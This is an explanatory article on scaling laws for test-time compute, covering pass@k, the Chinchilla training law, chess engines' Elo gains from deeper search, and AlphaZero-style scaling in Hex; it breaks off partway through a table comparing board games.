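# Scaling laws for search and test-time compute in board games and language models

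## What a thinking-time curve measures

Test-time compute is the computation that an AI system does on one problem after its training has finished. Researchers also call it inference compute or, informally, thinking time. A chess program uses it to look further ahead before choosing a move. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, uses it to write out a longer line of reasoning or to attempt the same question many times. Training compute is the computation that produced the system. The unit for both is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The amounts vary so widely that people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

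More training compute or test-time compute usually makes a system stronger, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how much stronger. A developer pays for training once but pays for test-time compute on every problem. Zhao points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that training improves all future answers, while extra test-time compute improves only the current one. A developer whose model will answer billions of easy questions therefore has more reason to spend on training, but a few very valuable questions may each justify a lot of test-time compute.

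A thinking-time curve plots the performance of a fixed, trained system against the test-time compute it is allowed to use. To interpret the curve, it helps to know how the system used the compute, what the performance scale measures, and what the curve's shape implies about how much compute is needed to improve performance.

### One long path, many finished answers, or a search

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its possible replies to a question form a tree that branches at every token. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by where in this tree they use extra computation.

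A system can use test-time compute to extend a single path, as when a language model writes a longer chain of thought (the reasoning text before its final answer). It can also generate many complete paths and choose among the finished answers by a vote or with a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker, a test suite or another model. Or it can score unfinished paths as it goes, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. Game programs use this last method, searching a tree of moves instead of tokens. Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player.

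The methods fail in different ways. A single chain of thought that starts from a misconception recovers only if the model corrects itself along the way. Independent attempts avoid this problem, but they fail if the selection method passes over a correct answer. A search that discards every branch leading to the right answer cannot find it, however much compute it uses afterwards.

For this reason Hariri and colleagues warn against treating the methods as interchangeable under one scalar "budget". They collected 80 answers from each of 20 model configurations to each of 120 competition mathematics questions. The configuration that was best with a single answer, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3, got 75.6% of the questions right on average. At least one of its 80 answers was correct for 91.7% of the questions. Taking the most common answer gave 78.3%. Taking the answer whose tokens the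 model rated most probable, on average, gave 65.8%, which is worse than the single-answer average. Generating the answers took the same amount of compute for each of the last three figures.

The compute on the horizontal axis is easy to miscount. The total should include the verifier's computation and any comparisons used to select an answer. If the selection rule compares every answer with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Two methods that each generate 80 answers may therefore use quite different amounts of compute.

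### Scales for games and for questions

In a game, strength shows only in results against other players. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, turns those results into ratings whose differences predict scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Here the difference is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and the expected score is the average result per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. At 400 points it is 91%. Because the formula uses only differences, a rating has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it, and 2,500 in one pool need not match 2,500 in another. The scale also has no upper limit, so a program can in principle keep gaining Elo forever.

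For questions with right and wrong answers, the usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, also called coverage: the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 9.6% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred, and more than 99.99% in a thousand. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this chance over its problems, so the curve's shape depends considerably on how much those problems vary in difficulty. Zhao stresses that the formula assumes attempts are independent, which is false when they share a mistake. It also assumes an oracle that picks out a correct answer whenever there is one.

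*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that measuring the fraction of correct attempts and putting it into the formula as p consistently underestimates pass@k. The paper instead generates n attempts, counts the failures, and computes the chance that k attempts drawn from the n without replacement are all failures. Subtracting that chance from 1 gives pass@k. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, this method gives a pass@10 of exactly 10%, while the simpler one gives 9.6%.

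### The training law and the price of a token

The best-known scaling laws concern training. Their performance measure is the loss, which records how badly a model predicts the next token of text; lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and training compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models and fitted what people now call the Chinchilla law, after a model they built to test their results:

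L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text.

Their published constants, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, were somewhat off because the fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents added to the error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the corrected law predicts a loss of 1.974, which is a floor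 of 1.817 plus penalties of 0.082 for limited model size and 0.075 for limited data.

The corrected constants imply that a given training budget is best spent on about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, adds that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss. Someone who also has to pay for running the model may prefer a smaller one trained for longer. In tests reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the law's predictions got worse the further they went beyond the compute range of the fitted data.

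Kaplan and colleagues count operations to derive two rules of thumb for converting N and D into compute. A model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so producing a token takes about 2N FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4N more, for a total of about 6N per training token and 6ND for the whole run. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the 6ND rule against a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found it within about 10%.

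Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating each token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. A 10,000-token chain of thought takes 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, so the model would have to write about 420 million of them to use as much compute as its training did. In general, generation has used as much compute as training once a model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

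The 2N rule omits the compute used to attend to earlier text, which grows with the length of that text. For models of the standard shape that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the omitted compute per token, as a fraction of 2N, is the text's length in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values it carries for each token). With a width of 4,096, the omitted compute reaches 2N at about 49,000 tokens. The rule is fine for short answers but underestimates the compute used by very long chains of thought.

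### Three shapes, and what a straight line costs

The Chinchilla penalties are power laws. In a power law, each tenfold increase in the resource multiplies the remaining gap by a constant factor. If a developer splits a growing training budget optimally between N and D, the corrected constants imply that ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic and the vertical axis shows the gap itself.

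On a log-linear curve, performance instead rises by a constant amount, such as 50 Elo points or eight percentage points, with each tenfold increase in thinking time. The curve looks straight when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, which is how most published thinking-time curves are plotted.

An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a convenient version:

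score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is compute, C_mid is the amount at which half of the total gain has arrived, and B sets the steepness. The formula comes from work on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for success, but it suits any score with a ceiling. It separates how fast a method improves from how high it can get, which are easy to confuse when looking at a short stretch of the curve. In the reinforcement learning experiments, many design choices changed the speed but barely moved the ceiling.

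The log-linear shape is the most likely to mislead. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that readers are used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as the chart of Moore's law, where a straight line means exponential progress. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that each equal gain takes exponentially more compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points, going from 20% to 80% takes a million times the compute per problem. Ord calls this pattern the signature of brute force, though he adds that refined methods can also need exponentially more compute. The chart that made such curves famous, from OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, had no numbers on its compute axis, so outsiders couldn't judge how much better than brute force o1 was.

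A percentage cannot rise in a straight line indefinitely. At ten points per tenfold increase, a score of 50% would reach 100% after five such increases, so the curve has to bend before then. Ord observes that benchmark curves tend to look straight between about 20% and 80% but form an S-curve over a wider range. The logistic, the most common S-curve, shows why. In the form that *EdgeBench* (2026) uses, the slope on a logarithmic axis is proportional to y(1 − y), where y is the score as a fraction of its ceiling. At 80% of the ceiling the slope is still 64% of its maximum, a drop that noisy data can easily hide, but at 95% it is down to 19%.

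It is hard to tell from the straight part of a curve where it will bend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a log-linear formula and the S-curve of Khatri and colleagues to reinforcement-learning runs. Both matched the fitted data almost perfectly, and the plateau usually appears only at more compute than most training budgets allow. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics but more erratic in coding and planning. These results concern training compute, but the difficulty comes from the formulas, so it also applies to test-time curves.

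Elo has no upper limit, so a thinking-time curve for a game can stay straight much longer than one that plots a bounded measure such as accuracy. This is partly due to the choice of scale. Suppose a program gains 100 Elo for every tenfold increase in search. Its Elo curve is a straight line. Its expected score against a fixed opponent of equal initial strength rises from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85% and 91%, so that curve flattens even though the program still gains 100 Elo at each step. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that many bounded measures have a corresponding unbounded one. For benchmark accuracy it is the logarithm of one over the error rate, which is roughly the number of nines in a reliability figure such as 99.9%. The paper estimates that under the Chinchilla law each halving of the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute; with the corrected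 exponents it would be nearer 50. Someone who needs a system to be right nearly always will see large differences between models with almost the same accuracy scores.

A better method can shift the whole curve to the left, steepen its slope or raise its plateau. A shift to the left reduces the compute needed for every level of performance by a constant factor. Ord regards this as modest progress when the compute needed grows exponentially, and he finds a steeper slope or a higher plateau more impressive. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning in game programs, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. It halves the exponent in the compute needed for a search and so doubles the slope.

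We need to measure the old and new systems at overlapping levels of compute to see which kind of change has happened. OpenAI's first results for o3, the successor to o1, on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark had no overlap. Even the lower-compute o3 setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's low setting, and the higher-compute one used more than a thousand times as much. The o3 scores were far higher, but we cannot tell from the chart alone how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from using more compute.

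## Chess programs: the return to deeper search

Chess has the longest record of thinking-time measurements. Since about 1980, programmers have repeatedly played two copies of the same program against each other, letting one copy search deeper or for longer. In early experiments, each extra ply added about 200 Elo, with no clear sign of a plateau. Later experiments, with more games and stronger programs, found that the gain shrinks.

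### How a program searches

A classical chess program generates every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each, and so on until it reaches a set depth. It scores the position at the end of each line with an evaluation function, a quick formula that adds up the values of the pieces and adjusts for factors such as king safety. Scores are usually measured in pawns, so +1 means the program's advantage is worth about one extra pawn.

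The program then carries the scores back up the tree, using a procedure called minimax. A position takes the highest score among the available moves if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's, because the opponent will presumably choose the reply that is worst for the program. At the top of the tree, the program plays the move with the highest score.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a six-ply minimax search has to score 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, end positions. Alpha-beta pruning finds an equally good move with far less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leads to +0.5 against the best reply. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines leads to −1. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most −1, and the program skips the other replies because B cannot beat A. Alpha is the score the program is already sure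 of elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the score the opponent can already limit the program to. The search abandons a position as soon as its value cannot fall between the two.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the best move first, a six-ply search has to evaluate only 2 × 35^3 − 1, or 85,749, end positions. It saves nothing if the best move always comes last. Programs therefore search to depth one, then two, then three, and so on, using each result to order the moves for the next search. The shallow searches add little time because the deepest search takes most of it. Nearly all strong chess programs have worked this way, though AlphaZero does not.

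### The cost of a ply

With perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by about the square root of 35, or 5.9, on average. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Playing Strength*, search time grows as this effective branching factor raised to the power of the depth. Depth is therefore proportional to the logarithm of compute. If each ply adds r Elo and multiplies the cost by b, then

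Elo per doubling of compute = r × log 2 / log b

If each extra ply of search adds r = 200 Elo and multiplies compute by b = 5.9, then a ply takes 2.56 doublings of compute, and each doubling adds about 78 Elo. Strength that rises linearly with depth therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

However, the amount of searching that a ply involves has changed over time. Modern programs follow forcing lines beyond the set depth and drop unpromising ones well before it, so a search set to depth 20 includes lines both longer and shorter than 20 plies. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of measurements on the leading open-source chess engine, lists how many positions each version searched from the start of the game. Going from depth 20 to depth 30 multiplied that number by 31 in Stockfish 9 but only by 10 in Stockfish 17. In Stockfish 17, each extra ply therefore multiplies the number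 of positions by about 1.26, so doubling the compute adds three plies, each much less thorough than a ply of full minimax. This makes Elo per doubling of compute a safer measure than Elo per ply for comparing programs from different periods.

### Self-play from Belle to Fritz

Ken Thompson ran the first self-play experiments with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. In the first, published in 1982, versions searching 3 to 8 plies each played 20 games against the version one ply deeper, and the average gain was 246 Elo per ply. In the second, which Thompson published with Joe Condon in 1983, every version from 4 to 9 plies played every other, for 300 games in all, and the average gain was 217. Belle's designers assumed that each extra ply multiplied the computation by 5.5, which makes these gains 100 and 88 Elo per doubling of computation. In experiments with four other programs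 over the next 14 years, the gain was between 195 and 232 Elo per ply.

The missing plateau was puzzling because a program that already plays perfectly cannot gain from more search. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, noted that deeper search had already shown diminishing returns in Othello and checkers. They argued that returns diminish in chess too, but that the effect is hidden because programs searching up to 9 plies make so many errors that a deeper version always has plenty of mistakes to exploit.

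Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, objected that the old results came from too few games. A version that scores 15 points in 20 games has gained 191 Elo by the rating formula, but under Heinz's statistical method the 95% confidence interval for its true expected score is 56% to 94%, or about 40 to 480 Elo. Such matches could neither establish constant returns nor rule them out. Heinz estimated that a match needs at least 1,000 games.

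His own experiment consisted of 17,150 games played by Fritz 6, a strong, commercially available program. In 2,500 of them, two identical versions searching 8 plies played each other to check that the openings were fair, and White scored an unremarkable 51.4%. The other 14,650 games made up seven matches between versions whose search depths differed by one ply.

| Depths in plies | Elo gain | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost | Share of decisive games won |
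|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 159 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 81% |
| 7 v 6 | 169 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 85% |
| 8 v 7 | 137 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 81% |
| 9 v 8 | 118 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 80% |
| 10 v 9 | 112 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 80% |
| 11 v 10 | 101 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 79% |
| 12 v 11 | 84 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 75% |

This was the first self-play experiment in chess to show diminishing returns at 95% confidence. The confidence ranges for the last four steps lie entirely below those for the first two. The experiment did not establish how quickly returns decline, and Heinz conceded that they might be constant from 5 to 8 plies and again from 8 to 12, though he thought this very unlikely.

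The last column of the table comes from his counts of wins and losses. The deeper version won about four-fifths of the decisive games until the share slipped at the end. The number of decisive games fell much more, because draws replaced some of the deeper version's wins while its loss rate barely changed.

### How often deeper search changes the move

Experimenters can also study deeper search without playing games. They have a program search a set of positions one ply deeper at a time and record how often its preferred move changes. In 1985, Monty Newborn proposed that the rating gain from each extra ply is proportional to how often the move changes at that ply.

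The early evidence here also seemed to show no decline in the return to deeper search. When Robert Hyatt and Newborn ran the program Crafty on 347 positions in 1997, its choice of move changed in 15% to 17% of searches at depths from 9 to 14 plies, with hardly any downward trend. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to 20 plies and found that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth, and falls faster for positions near the end of a game.

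Guid and Bratko (2007) explained part of the disagreement in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*. They had Crafty and a stronger program, Rybka, search more than 40,000 positions from World Championship matches to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. In positions that Crafty scored between 0 and +1, its move changed 36% of the time when the depth increased from 2 to 3 plies and 23% of the time when it increased from 11 to 12. In positions that it scored at +2 or more, its move changed 18% of the time between 11 and 12 plies. The rate of move changes will therefore fall faster with depth in a test set with many lopsided positions than in one with mostly balanced positions.

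Rybka, rated more than 250 points above Crafty, changed its move less often at every depth. In positions it scored between 0 and +1, the rate fell from 29% to 19%. A program with a better evaluation function is more likely to have chosen the right move already, so deeper search has less to correct. In a journal version, Guid and Bratko added a third program, Shredder, and drew the same conclusions.

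A program can also switch back and forth between two equally good moves without getting stronger. Heinz had therefore suggested counting only moves that the program had not preferred at any shallower depth. This stricter count falls much more steeply with depth. In the same balanced positions, Crafty found such a move in 26% of searches at 4 plies but in only 7.5% at 12 plies.

These rates give a rough check on Newborn's idea. Between 6 and 12 plies, Crafty's rate of changed moves fell by 28% and its rate of entirely new moves by 57%. Fritz's Elo gain per ply fell by 47% over the same depths. An exact match is unlikely because the programs and positions differ, but the rate of changed moves probably understates how quickly the value of an extra ply declines.

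### Modern engines

Recent experiments usually vary time instead of depth. In 2021 the computer chess site rebel13.nl had engines play themselves on a single processor core at an average of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds per move. Across all the games, Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 Elo from successive doublings of time, and Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27. Stockfish's dip and recovery may well be noise, since the 16-second version played only 1,000 games against four opponents, which leaves a 95% margin of roughly ±14 Elo on a single match.

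The site also tested weaker engines. The figures below come only from matches between each version and the one with twice the time, so they differ slightly from the pooled figures.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 s | 2 to 4 s | 4 to 8 s | 8 to 16 s | Draws, 8 v 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3,650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 92% |
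| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2,900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 53% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |

Starting from the same time per move, doubling that time gave Fruit more than three times as many Elo points as it gave Stockfish 14. Fruit still gains a roughly constant number of Elo points per doubling over this range, while the strongest engines made their largest gains at shorter times.

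Halving a chess engine's compute can have a small or large effect on its strength, depending on the starting budget. A 2021 LessWrong post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured Stockfish 8 from 17.5 million positions per move down to 4,300, halving the budget each time. The first halving lowered its rating by 14 Elo and the last by 335. In total, the engine lost about 1,400 Elo over a 4,096-fold reduction in compute. The losses do not grow steadily (four successive halvings gave 108, 67, 53 and 175 Elo), partly because the matches at the largest budgets had only 100 games each.

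An older experiment with Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013, produced a smoother curve. Doubling the number of positions it searched per move gained 303 Elo at 2,000 positions, 156 at 64,000 and 79 at 2 million. On average, each gain was about 13% smaller than the one before. If that trend continued, all further doublings together would add only about 550 Elo. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, a poster fitted a different levelling-off curve to 2016 results for Komodo, and another participant guessed from it that the gains would disappear at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800. Both ceilings are extrapolations, and each applies to a single engine.

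The gain from extra compute also depends on how well a program can use it. In an older Stockfish test with games of about a minute per side, giving one processor thread eight times as much time gained 218 Elo, or 73 per doubling. Using eight threads without the extra time gained only 179, because parallel searches duplicate some of each other's work.

There are more opinions than measurements on how much extra speed helps the engines of 2026. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote that doubling speed used to be worth about 70 Elo in chess and is now worth almost nothing to top engines, but gave no data. The best recent figures come from matches that the Stockfish project ran between versions 14 and 17, and they suggest that the gain depends heavily on how the games begin.

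### Draws, perfect play and evaluation

Draws limit how large a rating gain can be. If a fraction q of games will end in a draw however well the stronger side plays, its score cannot exceed 1 − q/2. When Stockfish 14 played itself at 16 seconds against 8, 89% of the games were drawn. If the version with more time had won all the remaining games, it would have scored 55.4%, a gain of 38 Elo. It gained 24, by winning 81% of the decisive games. At 2 seconds against 1, it had won 84% of them. As with Fritz, the version with more time won nearly as large a share of the decisive games at the longer time control, but far fewer games were decisive.

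The Stockfish project's matches allow a cleaner test because they used both ordinary openings and unbalanced ones, in which one side starts with a clear advantage. The engines played each opening twice, swapping colours. In each match of 71,680 games, Stockfish 17 had a fixed amount of time and Stockfish 14 had four, six or eight times as much. The table shows how much Stockfish 14 gained when its time increased from four to eight times Stockfish 17's.

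| Stockfish 14's time per game | Elo gain, ordinary openings | Elo gain, unbalanced openings | Growth in its ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, ordinary | Same, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 seconds | 26 | 59 | 4.1 times | 3.7 times |
| 4 to 8 minutes | 12 | 42 | 3.4 times | 3.0 times |

(The times leave out a small bonus that each side receives per move. The ratio counts a pair won 2–0 twice.)

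Between the short and long games, the value of a doubling fell by more than half with ordinary openings but by less than a third with unbalanced ones. A doubling multiplied the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, which ignores tied pairs, by a similar factor with both kinds of opening, and by only slightly less in the long games. In the 8-minute match, 92% of the pairs were tied with ordinary openings, compared with 49% with unbalanced ones. Much of the flattening in Elo therefore comes from openings that the engines can hold to a draw, and extra time still improves their chances in the rest. Even so, extra compute improves results from ordinary openings only a little.

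If perfect play from the usual starting position leads to a draw, as most people expect, two nearly perfect players will draw almost every game. The high draw rate is therefore often taken as a sign that engines are close to perfect play, but an engine's gains from extra time can also level off well below perfection. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, an informal single-thread test from 2026, Houdini had 15 minutes against 9 seconds for Stockfish 18 and still could not match it. Extra time helped Stockfish 14 but did not fully make up for what it lacked, since the amount it needed to equal Stockfish 17 rose from about 6 times in the shorter games to about 16 times in the longer ones.

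One thing they lack is a good evaluation function. Since version 12, Stockfish has replaced a formula written mainly by hand with a small neural network that is fast enough to run on huge numbers of positions. The table of engines above is consistent with the idea that the network reduces the need for search, since Stockfish 11, with the old evaluation, gained about twice as much or more from each doubling than Stockfish 14 did. A similar contrast appeared in 1990, when the chess machine Hitech gained 195 Elo per ply and Lotech, a version with some of its chess knowledge removed, gained 232, though that comparison had only 16 games per match.

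The effect of better evaluation on the return to extra search time is hard to separate from that of greater overall strength, because engines with better evaluation are also stronger and draw more. The Stockfish project's tests at about 5 seconds per game help a little. With unbalanced openings, version 11 was 231 Elo stronger than version 7, but both gained about the same from 20% more time (41 and 38 Elo), so greater strength alone did not reduce the return in the earlier versions. The return fell only after Stockfish adopted a neural evaluation. Version 12, the first with a network, still gained 37.5 Elo from 20% more time, but version 15 gained only 24.5.

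### Why self-play can exaggerate the gain

Most of these results come from engines playing themselves, so the two sides differ only in search budget. Because both evaluate positions the same way, the deeper version can anticipate its opponent's moves and search a little further, which leaves it well placed to exploit the opponent's mistakes. If their shared evaluation function misjudges a type of position, neither side may exploit the error. A different opponent might, and extra search may not help much against such an opponent. This is why rebel13.nl calls its self-play ratings "imaginary".

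John Kominek, who tests engines as a hobby, compared several versions of Stockfish in *Real engine ELO* (2026), a forum thread begun by Yves De Billoëz. The versions played one another at budgets of up to about 262,000 positions per move. Above that, up to 537 million, each version played only itself. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4,000 without levelling off, while those of the neural-network versions, 12 to 15.1, levelled off near 3,600. Kominek thought it plainly wrong to conclude that the older versions were far stronger at large budgets, and he expected Stockfish 15.1 to beat Stockfish 10 easily with equal budgets. He found that the neural-network versions could always secure draws from some openings, which limited their measured gains over weaker copies of themselves, while the older versions kept finding mistakes to exploit in their own play.

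Kominek later added matches between versions at the largest budgets. When Stockfish 11 played itself with 537 million positions per move against 268 million, the score corresponded to a gain of 45 Elo. The gap was only 15 Elo in the rating list that also counted its games against other opponents.

The choice of opponents can raise or lower a measured gain, and Stockfish's FAQ names the set of openings as another important factor. A figure for Elo per doubling should therefore come with the range of compute, the openings and the opponents used.

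## AlphaZero and Hex: training and search measured together

The chess experiments above varied how long an engine searched but left the engine itself unchanged. Programs like AlphaZero learn a game from scratch, so a researcher can stop training at any point, give the partly trained player any amount of search, and measure how its strength depends on both training and search. Andy Jones did this for the board game Hex in 2021 and found that, within limits, training compute and test-time compute can replace each other.

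### A network that learns from its own search

AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy output assigns a probability to each legal move. The value output predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The program chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, called a simulation, starts from the current position and works down the tree. At every position on the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

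Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path.

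The second term makes the search try moves it has rarely tried before. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a system of this kind with c = 1.5. Suppose its search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried the network's top-rated move, with P = 0.6, 80 times for an average value of 0.10, so that move scores 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21. It has tried an unlikely move, with P = 0.05, only twice for an average value of 0.30, so that move scores 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. The next simulation therefore follows the unlikely move. If the opponent turns out to have a good reply to it, its Q falls and the search returns to the top-rated move. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

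To train the network, the program plays games against itself, searching at every move. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received (π) and the eventual result of the game (z). Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's predicted result, p is its probability for each move, and the sum runs over the moves. (The full formula adds a small penalty for large weights.) The first term shrinks as the network predicts results better, and the second as its move probabilities approach the search's choices. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which then supply better moves to learn from.

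The loop works because search usually chooses much stronger moves than the network does alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore call search a "policy improvement operator" in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, was AlphaZero's predecessor and ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games. Earlier Go programs judged positions partly by playing quick games from them to the end, but AlphaGo Zero used only the network's value output, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains.

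Most of the compute used to train an AlphaZero system goes into search. Neumann and Gros (2022) estimate in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that their AlphaZero players evaluated about 2,000 positions for each one used to update the network. Training and test-time compute therefore both consist largely of evaluating positions during search.

### What search adds to a finished network

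DeepMind tested how much AlphaGo Zero's strength depended on search by having the network play its most probable move without looking ahead. The network reached a rating of 3,055 this way, compared with 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Without search, it was roughly level with the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 (3,144), but well below the one that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 (3,739).

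At the speed of the training games, five seconds would allow 20,000 simulations. The tested network was twice as deep, so the true number may have been nearer 10,000. With either number, search added an average of about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in evaluated positions. This average comes from only two data points, so it doesn't show whether the gain was steady across the range.

Braun's chess system provides more points on the curve. It has 6.3 million parameters and was trained in 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards. The ratings below come from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 with limited search.

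| Searches per move | Rating | Gain from the previous budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The gain per doubling falls from 141 Elo between 100 and 1,000 searches to 41 between 10,000 and 100,000. Each rating has a margin of error of about ±50, so the last two gains may not differ, but the overall decline is clear. The search method may explain some of it. To use the hardware efficiently, the system followed four lines at once at 10,000 searches and sixteen at 100,000, so it had to choose the moves in each line without the results of the others.

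The type of search matters too. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more Elo from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. They took this as evidence against the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. But the two programs also evaluated positions differently, and Stockfish has since added a neural network while keeping alpha-beta, so the result may be due as much to evaluation as to search.

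### Hex on seven board sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and the other the left and right. Draws are impossible, so they cannot flatten the rating curve as they do in chess. The difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models of different sizes on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them against perfect play, which existing software can achieve on boards this small. These ratings therefore have a fixed maximum, unlike the chess ratings in the previous section.

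For each board, Jones plotted the best rating that any snapshot reached with a given amount of training compute. This frontier starts flat, because a player with very little training is no better than a random one. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and flattens again at perfect play. The fitted lines have the same slope on every board, about 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute.

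Each step up in board size multiplies the training compute needed for perfect play by about 7, so a 9×9 board needs about 7^6, or 118,000, times as much as a 3×3 board. We can also calculate from the two fitted numbers that, with training compute held fixed, each step lowers performance by about 420 Elo relative to perfect play. Because the decline is regular, researchers can use experiments on small boards, which need less compute, to forecast results on larger ones.

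### The random-number model

A slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase means that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two-thirds of the games. Jones noticed the same win rate in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggested that a Hex player may have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and that the player with the better strategy wins. He acknowledged that the match could be a coincidence.

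The model makes a precise prediction. A player with compute A beats one with compute B with probability A/(A + B), which is the Elo formula for a rating difference of 400 × log10(A/B). Strength should therefore rise by 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, or 120 per doubling. Neumann and Gros use a more general formula with an adjustable exponent α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + (B/A)^α)

Strength then rises by 400α Elo per tenfold increase in compute, and the random-number model is the case α = 1. AlphaZero players were also trained on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and they end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board.

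| | α | Elo per tenfold training compute | Expected score with double the compute |
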